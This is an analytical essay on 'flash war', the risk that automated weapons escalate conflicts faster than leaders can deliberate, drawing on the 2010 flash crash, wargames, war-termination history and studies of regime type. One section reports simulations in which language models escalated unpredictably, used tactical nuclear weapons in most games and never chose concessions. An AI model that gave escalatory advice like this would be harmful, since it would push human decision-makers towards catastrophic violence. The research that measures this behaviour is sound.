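Multiplying the two sides' rates of response gives a rough model of an exchange of fire. If one side answers each attack with 1.5 times as much force and the other with twice as much, the fighting triples every round. If the second side instead answers with half the force of each attack, the product is 0.75 and the fighting dies out. One state can therefore dampen an exchange alone by programming a weaker response, but this would hurt it if the attack were deliberate.

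*Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, Scharre's study for the Center for a New American Security, applies the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents". Under this theory, a serious accident will eventually happen in a complex system if its parts interact in ways its designers didn't foresee and each failure immediately sets off the next. In the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the critical failures happened within 13 seconds, but the operators took two hours and 20 minutes to discover that a valve had stuck open. Scharre adds that thousands of drones running the same software could all make the same mistake at once, which is very unlikely with thousands of soldiers.

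Human approval doesn't always stop a computer's error from leading to an attack. In March 2003, during the Iraq war, an American Patriot battery's computer misidentified a British Tornado aircraft as a missile. The system for recognising friendly aircraft also failed, the operator accepted the computer's label, and the battery shot the Tornado down, killing its crew.

### The comparison with the 2010 stock market crash

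The name "flash war" comes from the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes, according to *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025). Regulators found that a fund had started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on a share index. The program set its pace by recent trading volume, regardless of price. High-frequency traders bought some of the contracts and resold them to each other, which raised the volume and made the program sell faster. In one 14-second period, these traders exchanged about 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 net.

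Duffy (2010), executive chairman of CME Group, which ran the futures exchange, told senators that the price then dropped sharply in about half a second. The exchange's software automatically paused trading for five seconds. CME Group (2010) says the pause gave traders time to change their orders, which brought buyers back. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* notes that the fund's program kept selling for more than five minutes after the pause, while prices rose.

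The crash shares the central mechanism of a flash war, in which programs that each follow sensible rules amplify each other's reactions faster than people can follow. Researchers later concluded that high-frequency trading contributed to the crash but did not cause it. Investors were already nervous about Greek debt that day. In a military crisis, too, political tension would probably be the underlying cause.

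A flash war would be slower than the comparison with automated trading suggests. A trade can take less than a millisecond, but a drone flying at 50 metres per second needs 200 seconds to cover 10 km. Ten such attacks, each launched after the last one landed, would take over half an hour. A regional commander would have time to notice, and a minister might have time to join a call. But cyber attacks, jamming and lasers have almost no travel time.

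Forces also run out, because a drone with one warhead can attack only once, whereas traders can resell the same contract indefinitely. If each side began by sending one drone and tripled the number with each attack, two swarms of 100 would each run short on their fifth attack. Someone would then have to send more forces for the fighting to escalate further, unless the two sides had automated that decision as well.

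In other respects, the comparison with a market crash understates the danger. Buyers eventually step in when a price falls, but a military may attack more when its enemy weakens. Exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices, but nobody can undo the sinking of a ship. The exchange also had the authority to halt trading for everyone at once. Altmann and Sauer point out that no such authority exists between states, and Scharre says there is no good way to call a timeout in a war.

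### Wargames with human players

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) describes a RAND wargame in which the speed of automated forces led to inadvertent escalation. Players also changed how much autonomy they gave their systems to signal resolve. In a real crisis, leaders might choose a riskier setting because the enemy would notice it. But this was one exploratory game, so it can't show how often such escalation would happen.

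Wargames suggest that decision-makers show restraint after losing a drone. In *Wargame of Drones*, Lin-Greenberg (2022) placed national security professionals in crises where an adversary shot down either a drone or a crewed aircraft. According to *The Remote Revolution*, the Pardee School's account of a talk he gave, none of the teams that lost a drone proposed retaliatory strikes, but every team that lost a crewed aircraft did. A survey experiment supported the results.

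Iran fit this pattern in June 2019, when it shot down an American Global Hawk drone and no wider war followed. The World's *Ladder theory part I* (2022) attributes this to the aircraft being a drone. Donald Trump said that a pilot aboard would have made a big difference, but he also said he cancelled the retaliatory strike because it might have killed 150 people.

People decided how to respond in all of these cases. An automated system that returns fire at whatever destroyed a drone would have done so in these cases too, unless its designers had programmed it to treat the loss of a machine differently. Lin-Greenberg also found that leaders take more military risks when they can send drones. He expects more frequent clashes of lower intensity, and each clash is another opportunity for automated systems to escalate a conflict by reacting to each other.

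CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* reports on randomized crisis games from early 2023 in which players were uncertain how far a rival had adopted AI. The rival's level of AI had no observable effect on the players' strategy, and they kept combining diplomacy and economic pressure with other tools. This suggests that people don't panic merely because an enemy has AI, but it is little evidence of what would happen in an exchange that ends before people can choose a strategy.

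### Wargames with language models

Even if people make every decision, advice from a language model could push them towards escalation. In a 2024 study, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five models play eight nations through a simulated 14-day crisis. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) explains that each nation chose from 27 actions, ranging from negotiating to starting a conflict, and that the simulation began with an invasion, a cyber attack or neither. Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI reports that all five models escalated in ways that were hard to predict. The most aggressive model was the only one not trained with human feedback, so a developer's choices can make a considerable difference.

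Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, ran 21 simulated nuclear crises between GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. On each turn, both sides chose at the same time from 30 options ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. Eight of the options were concessions, and no model ever chose one, even when losing.

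GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended games but in every game with a deadline. The deadline fixed the turn on which a losing side's defeat would become final, which gave that side a reason to gamble. It did not give the model less time to think, so the result is not strong support for the tempo argument. Payne also acknowledges that the games with deadlines had different scenarios, so the deadline may not explain the whole difference.

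The simulation sometimes replaced a player's choice with a more violent one to represent an accident or an unauthorised attack, and only the affected side knew about the change. GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war twice, both times because of such a change. It had already chosen an extreme option in each game, a final nuclear warning in one and an expanded nuclear campaign in the other. An accident is much more dangerous when deliberate decisions have already brought both sides close to the worst outcome.

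Models favored nuclear weapons much less when *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) asked them single questions instead of having them play out a crisis. Eight models gave 380,560 answers to variations of 151 scenarios. In the escalation scenarios, they chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use 8% to 23% of the time, depending on the model. Most of those answers were threats, and no model chose nuclear use in more than 1.9% of its answers.

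The answers were also unstable. When the researchers asked the same question about escalation five times, a model gave the same answer every time in only 43% of cases. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. Jensen and colleagues also cite *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), which found that some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when they reason in Japanese than in English.

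These studies are weak evidence about what states would do. The simulated governments had no voters, generals or capital to lose, the researchers supplied the options, and the companies have since released newer models. A 2024 study by Max Lamparth and colleagues did compare models with national security experts, and found that the models could be more aggressive in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* argues that researchers need to calibrate AI players and repeat games many times before relying on the results. The studies are more useful as a warning to staff officers that a model consulted during a crisis could give different advice if asked again a minute later.

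### Do wars begin by accident?

The historian Geoffrey Blainey argued in *The Causes of War* (1973) that no wars are accidental, although leaders often fail to foresee how long and bloody they will be. Trachtenberg's account of July 1914 supports this view, since he found that leaders knew where mobilisation would probably lead. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* gives reasons to expect caution with AI: leaders don't like to limit their own options in a crisis, and militaries want systems that work. However, it predicts that a state will take more risks with automation if it doubts that its nuclear forces could survive an attack.

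During the Cuban Missile Crisis, leaders contained an unintended escalation. On 27 October 1962, Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American U-2 spy plane without Moscow's approval, killing the pilot. Days earlier, Kennedy and his advisers had agreed to answer such an attack by bombing an anti-aircraft missile site. Kennedy held off, and the next day Nikita Khrushchev agreed to withdraw the Soviet nuclear missiles from Cuba. An automated system that carried out the agreed response would have bombed the site.

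Accidents can even help to end a war. Iran accepted a ceasefire with Iraq in 1988, about two weeks after the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. Some historians think Iranian leaders took the attack as a sign that the United States was about to enter the war against them.

The historical record Blainey relies on predates large autonomous forces. In earlier accidents, someone could choose not to respond. The record therefore shows that leaders usually decline to turn a small clash into a war. That gives some reason to expect that the loss of a few drones would not start one, but it is much less reassuring about weapons that could sink several ships and kill thousands of people before a leader heard of the fighting.

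### Why wars outlast their purpose

Leaders who can prevent further escalation may still be unable to end a war. *Toward Improved Theories of Victory in Conflicts with Nuclear Armed Adversaries* (2026), from CGSR, a research centre at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, treats discouraging escalation, encouraging de-escalation and securing a durable peace as separate objectives that no single theory can cover.

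Fred Iklé, an American strategist who later became a senior Pentagon official, wrote the classic study of how wars end, *Every War Must End* (1971). He observed that governments plan their opening campaigns in detail but give little thought to how the fighting will stop. Once at war, they misjudge how much strength the enemy has left and hope that one more offensive will succeed. Casualties make compromise harder, because a modest settlement seems to betray the dead. Hardliners call anyone who proposes terms a traitor. The leaders who started the war have the most to lose by admitting failure, so the war often continues until a new government takes over.

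None of these obstacles depends on fast weapons, though speed could make the problem of casualties worse. If thousands of people died in the first hour, leaders would feel pressure to justify the losses before they had decided what the war was for.

Automated forces might also remove a reason to end a war. Scharre told 80,000 Hours that people will probably have to suffer and die before ending a war becomes politically possible. If so, two states could exchange drones for years because neither cares much about losing machines, the same indifference that restrained Lin-Greenberg's players. The Iran war is a partial counterexample, because it became unpopular in the United States with 23 American deaths, far fewer than in Korea or Vietnam. Voters may object to a war's cost or purpose even when machines do much of the fighting.

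### What it takes to stop the fighting

Even when leaders on both sides want to stop, each side needs someone with the authority to order a halt, communications that can carry the order, forces that obey it, and a way to check that the enemy has stopped. A declaration alone is not enough. Trump claimed in May that hostilities with Iran had terminated, but American strikes resumed that summer.

The faster an operation moves, the more damage it does before a halt order arrives. At the pace of the Iran campaign's first day, forces would have struck about 42 more targets for each hour the order took to reach them.

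Diplomats can allow for delay if they know how long it will last. The 1814 Treaty of Ghent, which ended the war between Britain and the United States, set time limits for ships that might not have heard about the peace. Captors had to return any ship they took more than 12 days after ratification near the American coast, or more than 120 days after it in the most distant waters.

Compliance with a ceasefire is harder to check when machines are still fighting. A drone attack an hour after the ceasefire begins could be a deliberate violation, or it could result from an old order. Altmann and Sauer propose that weapons carry a tamper-resistant "glass box" that records sensor data and human commands. They designed it to enforce a ban on autonomous weapons, but its records could also show when a drone received its last order. Inspecting the records would take time, so both governments would have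 to hold their fire during the inspection.

The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law at the University of Pennsylvania warns that a human in the loop may only delay escalation unless there is a way to halt it on all sides. One government can recall its own swarm, but the enemy's swarm may then attack an easier target.

#### Weapons out of contact

A radio order can recall a drone only if the drone receives it. Jamming can block the signal, and because most radio waves don't travel far through seawater, an underwater drone may have to surface to get new instructions.

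The weapon also has to distinguish real orders from fake ones sent by an enemy. Hiroo Onoda, a Japanese army lieutenant, kept fighting in the Philippines until 1974 because he thought the leaflets announcing the end of the Second World War were fake. He stopped when his former commander came in person to relieve him. Strict authentication makes it harder for an enemy to send a drone a fake order, but it also means nobody can recall the drone if the people with the codes are dead.

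Sea mines posed the same problem long before drones. Most mines can't receive orders once they're laid, and mines from both world wars still turn up in the North Sea and the Baltic. CNAS compares losing control of autonomous weapons to "accidental mining" over a much wider area.

Governments dealt with mines mainly by limiting how long they stayed dangerous. A 1907 Hague convention required unanchored contact mines to become harmless within an hour after the party that laid them lost control of them. It also obliged states to do their utmost to remove their mines after a war.

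The American mining of Haiphong, North Vietnam's main port, suggests that timers can work well. In May 1972, US aircraft dropped mines that activated after a delay, giving ships time to leave, and that had timers to disable the mines later. The peace agreement of January 1973 made the United States responsible for clearing them. The clearance force set off only one mine, largely because the timers had already disabled the others. The United States suspended the clearance for about two months to press North Vietnam over ceasefire violations. Weapons left in place after a war can therefore become a bargaining tool, even when their owner has promised to remove them.

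Unlike a mine, an autonomous drone that loses contact can move. Ships can avoid a charted minefield, but a drone might attack a base far from the front, where leaders would be more likely to take the attack for a new offensive. An aerial drone will run out of fuel within hours or days, while an underwater drone might last for months. The rule in Directive 3000.09 that a weapon must finish its attack within a set time matters most for such long-lasting weapons. A timer works even if no commander survives, but an enemy who learns the setting can wait for it to expire.

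#### Leaders killed at the outset

An attack that kills an enemy's leaders may kill the only people who could order its forces to stop. Altmann and Sauer expect small autonomous drones to offer new ways to carry out such attacks.

In 1945 the United States let Japan's emperor remain on the throne, partly because Japanese forces would obey his order to surrender. Even then, a group of officers seized the palace grounds overnight to prevent the broadcast of his announcement. The government also sent members of the imperial family to commanders overseas to make sure they complied. In Germany, by contrast, Adolf Hitler's refusal to surrender was an obstacle until his suicide on 30 April 1945. His successor, Karl Dönitz, authorised a surrender a week later.

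After a leader dies, ending a war depends on whether a successor wants peace and can make the forces obey. Ali Khamenei's death did not prevent a ceasefire in Iran, which began within six weeks, but it may have made the halt slower and less complete. Some units had apparently kept firing on earlier instructions, and clashes continued after the ceasefire began.

Nuclear war might leave no time for a successor to establish control. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to ensure that its forces could retaliate even if its leaders were dead. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* reports that, by most accounts, the system would contact the general staff after detecting a nuclear attack. If nobody answered, it would transfer launch authority to local commanders and fire rockets that broadcast the order. Experts disagree about how it worked and whether the Soviet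 Union ever fully deployed it. Such a system can't negotiate a ceasefire, so any state that plans to attack an enemy's leadership needs to consider beforehand who would be left to agree to one.

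## Whether faster war favours authoritarian governments

A government that accepts the dangers of automated forces may still refuse to slow down if it thinks a rival would gain from the pause. That fear is greatest when the rival's ruler doesn't have to ask a legislature. The worry is much older than AI. Alexis de Tocqueville thought democracies "decidedly inferior" in foreign affairs, and Desch (2002), in *Democracy and Victory*, quotes John F. Kennedy as saying that a democracy is at a disadvantage against a system built primarily for war. Applied to AI, the argument is:

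1. Authoritarian leaders decide faster, because they need no vote and no public debate.
2. The side that decides faster wins.
3. Machine-speed war therefore favours authoritarian states, and democracies must copy them or lose.

### Deciding to fight and deciding in the field

A ruler who answers to nobody can start a war quickly, but democracies can also move fast. Argentina's military junta planned its invasion of the Falkland Islands in secret and landed on 2 April 1982. The House of Commons debated the invasion the next day, the first ships of the British task force sailed on 5 April, and the Argentine garrison surrendered in June. Elected leaders can also skip the debate, as Donald Trump did before attacking Iran. Preparations often take longer than the decision. Russia spent months massing troops around Ukraine before it invaded in February 2022, which would have given an independent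 parliament plenty of time to debate the war.

Some authoritarian leaders also face limits. *Exchange on Democracy and Victory* (Ball, Reiter and colleagues, 2011) cites the political scientist Jessica Weeks, who argued that institutions in several types of authoritarian regime make leaders cautious about crises and wars.

Once fighting starts, an army's speed depends on thousands of decisions by officers close to the enemy. AI affects these decisions most, and many authoritarian armies make them slowly because their rulers want them to.

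### Why some rulers keep their armies slow

An army strong enough to seize an enemy's capital can also overthrow its own government. Rulers who fear this organise the military to prevent it, which is called "coup-proofing". They promote loyal officers over able ones, restrict large exercises because they give units a chance to plot together, keep commanders from talking to each other, and require permission from the top before units move. In *The Dictator's Army*, Talmadge (2015) groups such practices under promotion, training, command and information, and argues that regimes facing serious coup threats tend to waste military power.

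Coup-proofing slows decisions in battle. An officer who sees a gap in the enemy's line has to ask permission, and the gap may close before the answer comes. If the ruler punishes officers who act on their own and fail, waiting is safer for them even when it loses the battle.

Iraq remained a dictatorship throughout its war with Iran from 1980 to 1988, but its army became faster once Saddam Hussein trusted his officers more. In the early years he controlled his generals closely, and the army fought poorly. After Iran captured the Faw peninsula in 1986, he let his commanders plan and train more freely, and in April 1988 they retook it in about two days.

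Authoritarian states can have armies that act quickly if their rulers feel safe enough to delegate. *Automation and the Future of Command and Control* (Simonetti and Tripodi, 2020) traces "mission command", in which a commander states the goal and subordinates choose how to reach it, to the Prussian general Helmuth von Moltke the Elder. Neither he nor his nephew, who led the German general staff in 1914, served a democracy. Iran is a more recent example, since its provincial commands could fight without orders from Tehran. But the Revolutionary Guards exist to protect the regime, so Iran's leaders had more reason to trust them than most rulers have to trust an army.

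### Party control and AI in China's forces

The People's Liberation Army (PLA) belongs to the Communist Party, not to the Chinese state. At regiment level and above, a commander shares leadership with a political commissar of equal standing, who oversees loyalty, personnel and morale and usually runs the unit's party committee. The committee makes major decisions collectively, and the commander carries out the military ones. In an emergency, the two officers can act first and answer to the committee afterwards. This saves time only if they are confident the committee will agree that it was an emergency.

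*Command Confrontation* (Kania, 2025) describes PLA command as centralised at the strategic level, though PLA writers recognise that front-line commanders need initiative. The party doubts that all of them can use it well. Blasko, a retired US Army officer, told a US congressional commission that the PLA, in its own assessments, questions the ability of "some" leaders to lead in combat and the force's loyalty to the party. One official slogan, the "Five Incapables", refers to officers who can't judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make operational decisions, deploy troops or handle the unexpected.

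Chinese strategists expect "intelligentised" warfare, in which AI shapes most military activity, to replace warfare based on information networks. Iida (2022), in *PLA's Perception about the Impact of AI on Military Affairs*, says they assume that humans and machines will routinely make command decisions together. According to CSBA, a Washington think tank, Chinese theorists believe this could greatly improve the PLA's centralised decision-making. Some Chinese writers also expect AI to increase the advantage of moving first, according to CNA's *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare*, so people on both sides of the rivalry believe they will lose if they wait.

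But the PLA does not have an AI system that can run a war. NBR's *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs* describes an AI "command brain" as a distant prospect, hindered by political risk, unreliable software and poor data.

Russia has used software to deal with a similar weakness. Its Svod system combines data from drones, other sensors and battlefield reports into one picture for commanders and forward units. Project Ploughshares' *The Autonomous Conductor* reports that Russia introduced it partly because its officers could not make timely decisions in individual engagements. Svod is also less centralised than some systems the United States has tried to build. Russia, the more authoritarian state, was trying to make up for slow field command, partly by giving lower-level units more information.

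### Can software replace officers a ruler doesn't trust?

A ruler who distrusts his officers could rely on AI without fearing that it would plot a coup. If it let him follow the battle directly and send sound orders to every unit, he could keep tight control without the delays of coup-proofing. China's leader, Xi Jinping, has a strong reason to want this. In January 2026 the defence ministry announced investigations of two of his most senior generals, Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli. That left the Central Military Commission, which commands the PLA, with only two of its seven members: Xi and an officer whose career was in discipline inspection. Lim (2026), in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, attributes both the purges and the investment in AI to Xi's distrust of his commanders. Lim cites a study of thousands of Chinese procurement requests by Sam Bresnick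 and colleagues, who thought China's leaders might use AI to compensate for a "weak and inexperienced" officer corps.

The PLA's official newspaper rejects that idea. An article it published on the last day of 2024 said that AI "must remain a tool guided by human judgment", according to The Star's *China’s military warns that AI cannot replace human decision-making on battlefield* (2025). Lim found 45 articles in 2018 and 153 in 2025 that explicitly left the final decision or responsibility with a human commander. The number of articles mentioning AI grew by a smaller proportion, from 967 to 2,513. These counts come from keyword searches of a newspaper that the commission controls, so they show the official position, not what officers believe or what Xi will do.

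Even with perfect software, a ruler would have to delegate most strikes, and delegating them to software means trusting whoever builds and maintains it.

Bad data may be a worse problem. Suppose a brigade commander who has seen superiors disappear in a purge reports that 90 of his 100 missile launchers are ready, when only 60 are. Planning software assigns them 90 targets, and a third of the strikes never happen. A faster computer would produce the same faulty plan sooner. FPRI's *AI Dependence and Political Blind Spots Undermine Beijing's War Strategy* (2025) warns that Chinese subordinates filter intelligence to suit the leadership, and compares the possible result to Russia's miscalculations in Ukraine.

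The Chinese military knows that officers falsify reports. Disciplinary regulations issued at the end of 2025 warned against "fabricated training results", and the phrase "data fabrication" appeared 24 times in the PLA's newspaper in the first half of 2026, up from six in all of 2025. Lim found no article that connected pressure from the purges to bad data in military AI, though editors may be unable to print such a claim.

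As Lim points out, false reports mainly affect software that draws on readiness, supply and personnel records. Systems that find targets in satellite images or track submarines depend much less on what officers say. An authoritarian state could therefore have fast, accurate targeting but a badly mistaken idea of whether it can win the war. Democracies have bad data too, as the outdated file on the school in Minab showed, but their officers usually risk less by pointing out the errors.

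### Who has won past wars

Reiter and Stam's *Democracies at War* (2002) found that democracies have a better record in war than dictatorships, the opposite of what would be expected if fast political decisions won wars. Since 1815, democracies had won more than three quarters of the wars they fought. They won 93% of the wars they started, compared with 60% for dictatorships, though the 93% figure comes from only about 15 wars. Reiter and Stam's *Democracy, War Initiation, and Victory* (1998), which covered wars from 1816 to 1982, found that democracies that started wars were significantly more likely to win, even after allowing for strategy, terrain and military capability. The link was weaker for democracies that were attacked.

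Reiter and Stam give two main explanations for democracies' victories in war. The first is that democracies choose their wars carefully, because elected leaders expect voters to punish them for a defeat and because they get better information. People can criticise a plan openly, and officers can give bad news without fearing for their safety. The second is that democracies fight better because their soldiers and junior leaders show more initiative. If initiative explains the victories, democracies already have an advantage in the field decisions where speed matters most. But a faster decision to fight could make democracies worse at war if they win because they choose carefully.

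*Political Regimes and Institutional Design as Factors in War* (Lytvyn and Demchenko, 2026) gives more recent counts of wars between states from 1919 to 2020, with each country in a war counted separately.

| Type of regime | Victories | Draws | Defeats | Share won, all outcomes | Share won, without draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democratic | 27 | 7 | 6 | 68% | 82% |
| Hybrid | 8 | 9 | 19 | 22% | 30% |
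| Autocratic | 20 | 17 | 25 | 32% | 44% |

These figures don't allow for wealth, military strength or allies. When a large coalition wins, every democracy in it adds another victory.

#### The case against a democratic advantage

In *How Smart and Tough Are Democracies*, Alexander Downes (2009) challenged the statistics behind *Democracies at War*. Its main analysis left out draws and treated countries that joined a war already under way as if they had started it or been its targets. Downes argues that draws belong in the test because a leader who starts only winnable wars should avoid stalemates as well as defeats. When he added draws and put joiners in their own category, democracies still won somewhat more often, but the difference was no longer statistically significant.

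His main example is Vietnam, where domestic politics pushed an elected leader towards a bad war. Lyndon Johnson's top officials knew that escalation would probably lead to a long and costly stalemate, but Johnson escalated, partly because he feared that withdrawal would cause a backlash and wreck his domestic programme.

By Desch's count, democracies won 23 of 28 wars, or 82%, excluding three draws, and 74% with the draws included. But he argues that many of these victories are weak evidence that democracy helps states win wars, because the winner was far stronger than its enemy or had a powerful undemocratic ally. The Second World War counts as a democratic victory even though Germany defeated France in 1940 and the Soviet Union later helped defeat Germany.

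Downes and Desch cast doubt on the claim that democracy causes victory. But to show that faster war favours authoritarian governments, we would need evidence that freedom from debate has helped them win, not just that they win as often as democracies. None of these counts of war outcomes provides that evidence.

Authoritarian states seem to have an advantage in long wars. Nakao (2026), in *Democratic victory and war duration*, notes that democracies appear less likely to win the longer a war lasts, and considers whether their armies become less effective over time. In one statistical model of wars from 1816 to 1990, democracies became much more likely to quit or settle for a draw after about 18 months. If AI made wars shorter, this pattern would favour democracies. But faster strikes don't necessarily shorten wars, and the war in Ukraine was in its fifth year by spring 2026.

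### What democracies would give up by copying their rivals

A democracy that decided on war in secret would lose some of the benefits of deliberation and keep others. In his exchange with Downes, Reiter points out that voters learn of an open war as soon as it begins, so a leader who planned it in secret can still lose office if it goes badly. Secrecy can also preserve surprise. But the leader loses outside criticism of the plan and so is more likely to misjudge the outcome. Reiter and Stam think this is one reason covert operations such as the Bay of Pigs landing often fail.

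Downes replies that nobody has shown that public debate improves decisions to go to war. Governments can manipulate it, as critics say George W. Bush's administration did before invading Iraq in 2003. He thinks any democratic advantage in information must come from healthier relations between politicians and officers, which not all democracies have. If he is right, skipping public debate would do less military harm than Reiter expects, but not hearing the generals' objections could still do a lot of harm.

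Simonetti and Tripodi warn that when new technology lets political leaders follow a battle in real time, they may bypass their staff's advice, manage small units directly and find preventive war more tempting. A democracy's military could then come to work in some ways like a coup-proofed army, even though its leaders don't fear a coup, and its field decisions could become slower as a result.

In *War and Democratic Backsliding*, Benmelech and Monteiro (2026) used conflicts since 1948 to test whether becoming more authoritarian helps governments win. They found that the start of a conflict causes a large and lasting decline in democracy, as governments censor the media, purge judges and suspend constitutions. These changes did not make victory more likely, and unstable institutions made it less likely. The study undercuts the idea that wars require such changes, but the decline appeared only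 in certain settings, including civil wars and first-time conflicts, so it is a weaker guide to how an established democracy would fare against another major power.

Democracies can also speed up field decisions without shortening the decision to go to war. A country can let a ship's captain shoot down a missile without asking permission and still require its president to ask Congress before starting a war. Project Ploughshares quotes the researcher Zena Assaad, who calls the pressure to keep pace a "fabricated fear of falling behind". "Fabricated" goes too far for missile defence, where seconds matter, but it fairly describes the argument that a war planned for weeks leaves no time for a vote.

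### What the wars in Ukraine and Iran can test

Russia's invasion of Ukraine is a reasonable test of whether avoiding debate helps a government win wars. Vladimir Putin decided to invade after consulting a small circle of advisers, and the troops he sent towards Kyiv withdrew within weeks. About a month into the war, Stam argued in *Why democracies win more wars than autocracies* that Ukraine's success was a sign that autocracies have few advantages on the battlefield. That conclusion was premature, because four years later neither Russia nor Ukraine had won. The war is also a weak test of whether democracies choose wars well, because Ukraine did not choose to go to war.

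According to the 18-month pattern, the democratic side becomes more likely to quit after 18 months of war. Ukraine reached 18 months in August 2023 and was still fighting in spring 2026. However, a country defending its own territory may have no acceptable way to quit, and some datasets class Ukraine as a hybrid regime rather than a democracy.

Researchers could study Russian units that use the Svod software to learn whether software can partly make up for a ruler's distrust of officers. It can if these units strike much sooner after finding a target, even though their officers have no more authority than before. If strikes get faster only where officers can also fire without asking permission, the delay came from the command system and the software did little to reduce it.

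In the Iran war, the United States and Israel struck first and very quickly, but the United States was still at war nine months later. That counts against the idea that the faster side wins, at least if winning means ending the war on its own terms. The war could also test whether skipping deliberation leads democracies to choose badly, but only if researchers decide beforehand what would count as evidence. Otherwise, a supporter of Reiter and Stam could blame a defeat on the missing debate in Congress and credit a victory to Trump's fear of the voters. The most useful evidence would be records showing what his advisers told him before 28 February about the war's likely length and cost, and whether anyone who disagreed was heard.

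## Building delay into crisis decisions

When weapons act faster than leaders can deliberate, leaders can try to create slack, which is time deliberately kept or built into a decision process so that they need not act at once. Governments have done this through earlier warning, forces that survive a first strike, distance between opposing forces, required pauses or second approvals, and agreed channels for clearing up misunderstandings. According to the tempo argument, leaders will give up slack in a crisis because the side that waits loses.

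### Schelling's model of mutual fear

Two governments may fight even though both would prefer peace. Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, illustrated this with a homeowner who takes a gun downstairs at night and meets an armed burglar. Both would like the burglar to leave quietly. But the burglar may shoot because he fears the homeowner will, and the homeowner may shoot because he expects the burglar to think that way. Schelling asked whether such fears could compound through a "multiplier" effect even between rational players who understood their predicament.

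An example with invented numbers shows how they could. The table gives one side's result for each combination of choices, and the same numbers apply to the other side. Peace counts as zero, and every other outcome is a loss because even a successful surprise attack starts a war.

| | Other side waits | Other side strikes |
|---|---|---|
| This side waits | 0 | −100 |
| This side strikes | −10 | −70 |

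A government that is sure the other will wait does best by waiting. If it is sure the other will strike, it does best by striking first or at the same time. Its choice therefore depends on *p*, the probability it gives to an attack:

result of waiting = −100*p*

result of striking = −10(1 − *p*) − 70*p* = −10 − 60*p*

Waiting is better as long as *p*, the chance that the rival will attack, is below 25%. Suppose one government sees a 10% chance that its rival will attack by mistake, which alone is not enough to make it strike. But it also sees a 20% chance that the rival will attack out of fear if there is no mistake. The total is 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.20 = 28%, so the government strikes, although both governments wanted peace.

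Software could produce the same result. United Nations University describes an AI that estimates a 70% chance of aggression and puts its side's forces in a defensive posture. The rival's AI interprets the posture as preparation for an attack and responds, which seems to confirm the first estimate.

Suppose one state moves its missiles to submarines. If its rival strikes first, the state loses 75 instead of 100 because it can still fight back, and the rival loses 50 instead of 10 because the submarines will retaliate. The state with submarines will now wait unless it thinks an attack is more than 67% likely, and its rival will wait unless it thinks one is more than about 63% likely. The first state has made both sides more patient without the rival's consent. If the rival also moves its missiles to submarines, both thresholds rise to 91%.

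In the model, patience doesn't help if one government values a surprise attack more than peace, because that government would strike even if it were certain that the other would wait.

### Forces that can wait

In the 1950s many people assumed that two nuclear powers would automatically deter each other. Albert Wohlstetter, an analyst at RAND, questioned this in *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, arguing that weapons deter an attack only if enough of them would survive it. Schelling argues in *Meteors, Mischief, and War* that weapons that can survive an attack also protect against wars that start from accidents and false alarms.

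Survivable forces can give leaders time to deliberate, as in Britain, which keeps one missile submarine hidden on patrol at all times. During the Cold War the crew had to be ready to fire within minutes, but since 1998 the normal notice has been several days. A prime minister would lose little by waiting for better information, provided that someone with authority survived to give the order.

A limit on the number of missiles can make waiting more dangerous. Schelling (1980), in *The strategy of conflict*, first published in 1960, considered a state that needs a certain number of its missiles to survive an attack. If it needs 100, and each attacking missile has a 50% chance of destroying its target, the attacker needs about 200 missiles to reduce a force of 200 to 100. Against a force of 400 it needs about 800, and against 800 it needs about 2,400, because each full round of attacks only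 halves what is left. A treaty that cut both sides to low numbers could therefore make a surprise attack easier. This argument weakened once a single missile could carry several warheads and destroy several silos.

Aircraft can survive by dispersing. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, the US Strategic Air Command spread its B-47 bombers over more than 30 airfields. But dispersal during a crisis can look like preparation for an attack, so it is safer to spread forces out routinely, before tension rises.

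#### Taking missiles off alert

A government can also make its own weapons slower to launch. On 27 September 1991, without waiting for a treaty, George H. W. Bush ordered American bombers to end their round-the-clock alert and took 450 Minuteman II missiles off alert. About a week later, Mikhail Gorbachev took more than 500 Soviet missiles off alert, also without a treaty.

Taking missiles off alert creates delay by requiring physical work before launch. If technicians have to reconnect a part or reinstall a warhead before a missile can fly, a false alarm that lasts 15 minutes can't cause a launch. In a real attack, the same delay prevents leaders from launching before the incoming missiles hit, so they have to absorb the attack and decide afterwards how to respond.

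The main risk of taking missiles off alert is a race to put them back on alert in a crisis. If one side could finish in 6 hours and the other in 24, the faster side would have its greatest advantage for 18 hours. Taking missiles off alert therefore works best for states with submarines or other forces that don't depend on winning that race.

### Distance, notice and direct lines

American and Soviet warships regularly harassed each other in the 1960s. In May 1967 the US destroyer *Walker* collided with two Soviet ships in two days. A 1972 agreement between the two governments required captains to stay clear of the other side's formations and use agreed signals when manoeuvring nearby. It also barred them from simulating attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at the other side's ships. The navies also met every year to discuss incidents.

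The agreement gave captains more time to judge what another ship was doing, though it didn't set a minimum distance. It needed no inspectors, since each crew could see a violation for itself and both navies wanted to avoid collisions. Rules like these would suit uncrewed ships, because software can measure distance and switch off a targeting radar more easily than it can judge hostile intent. In 2014, the United States and China agreed on similar but non-binding rules for encounters at sea and in the air.

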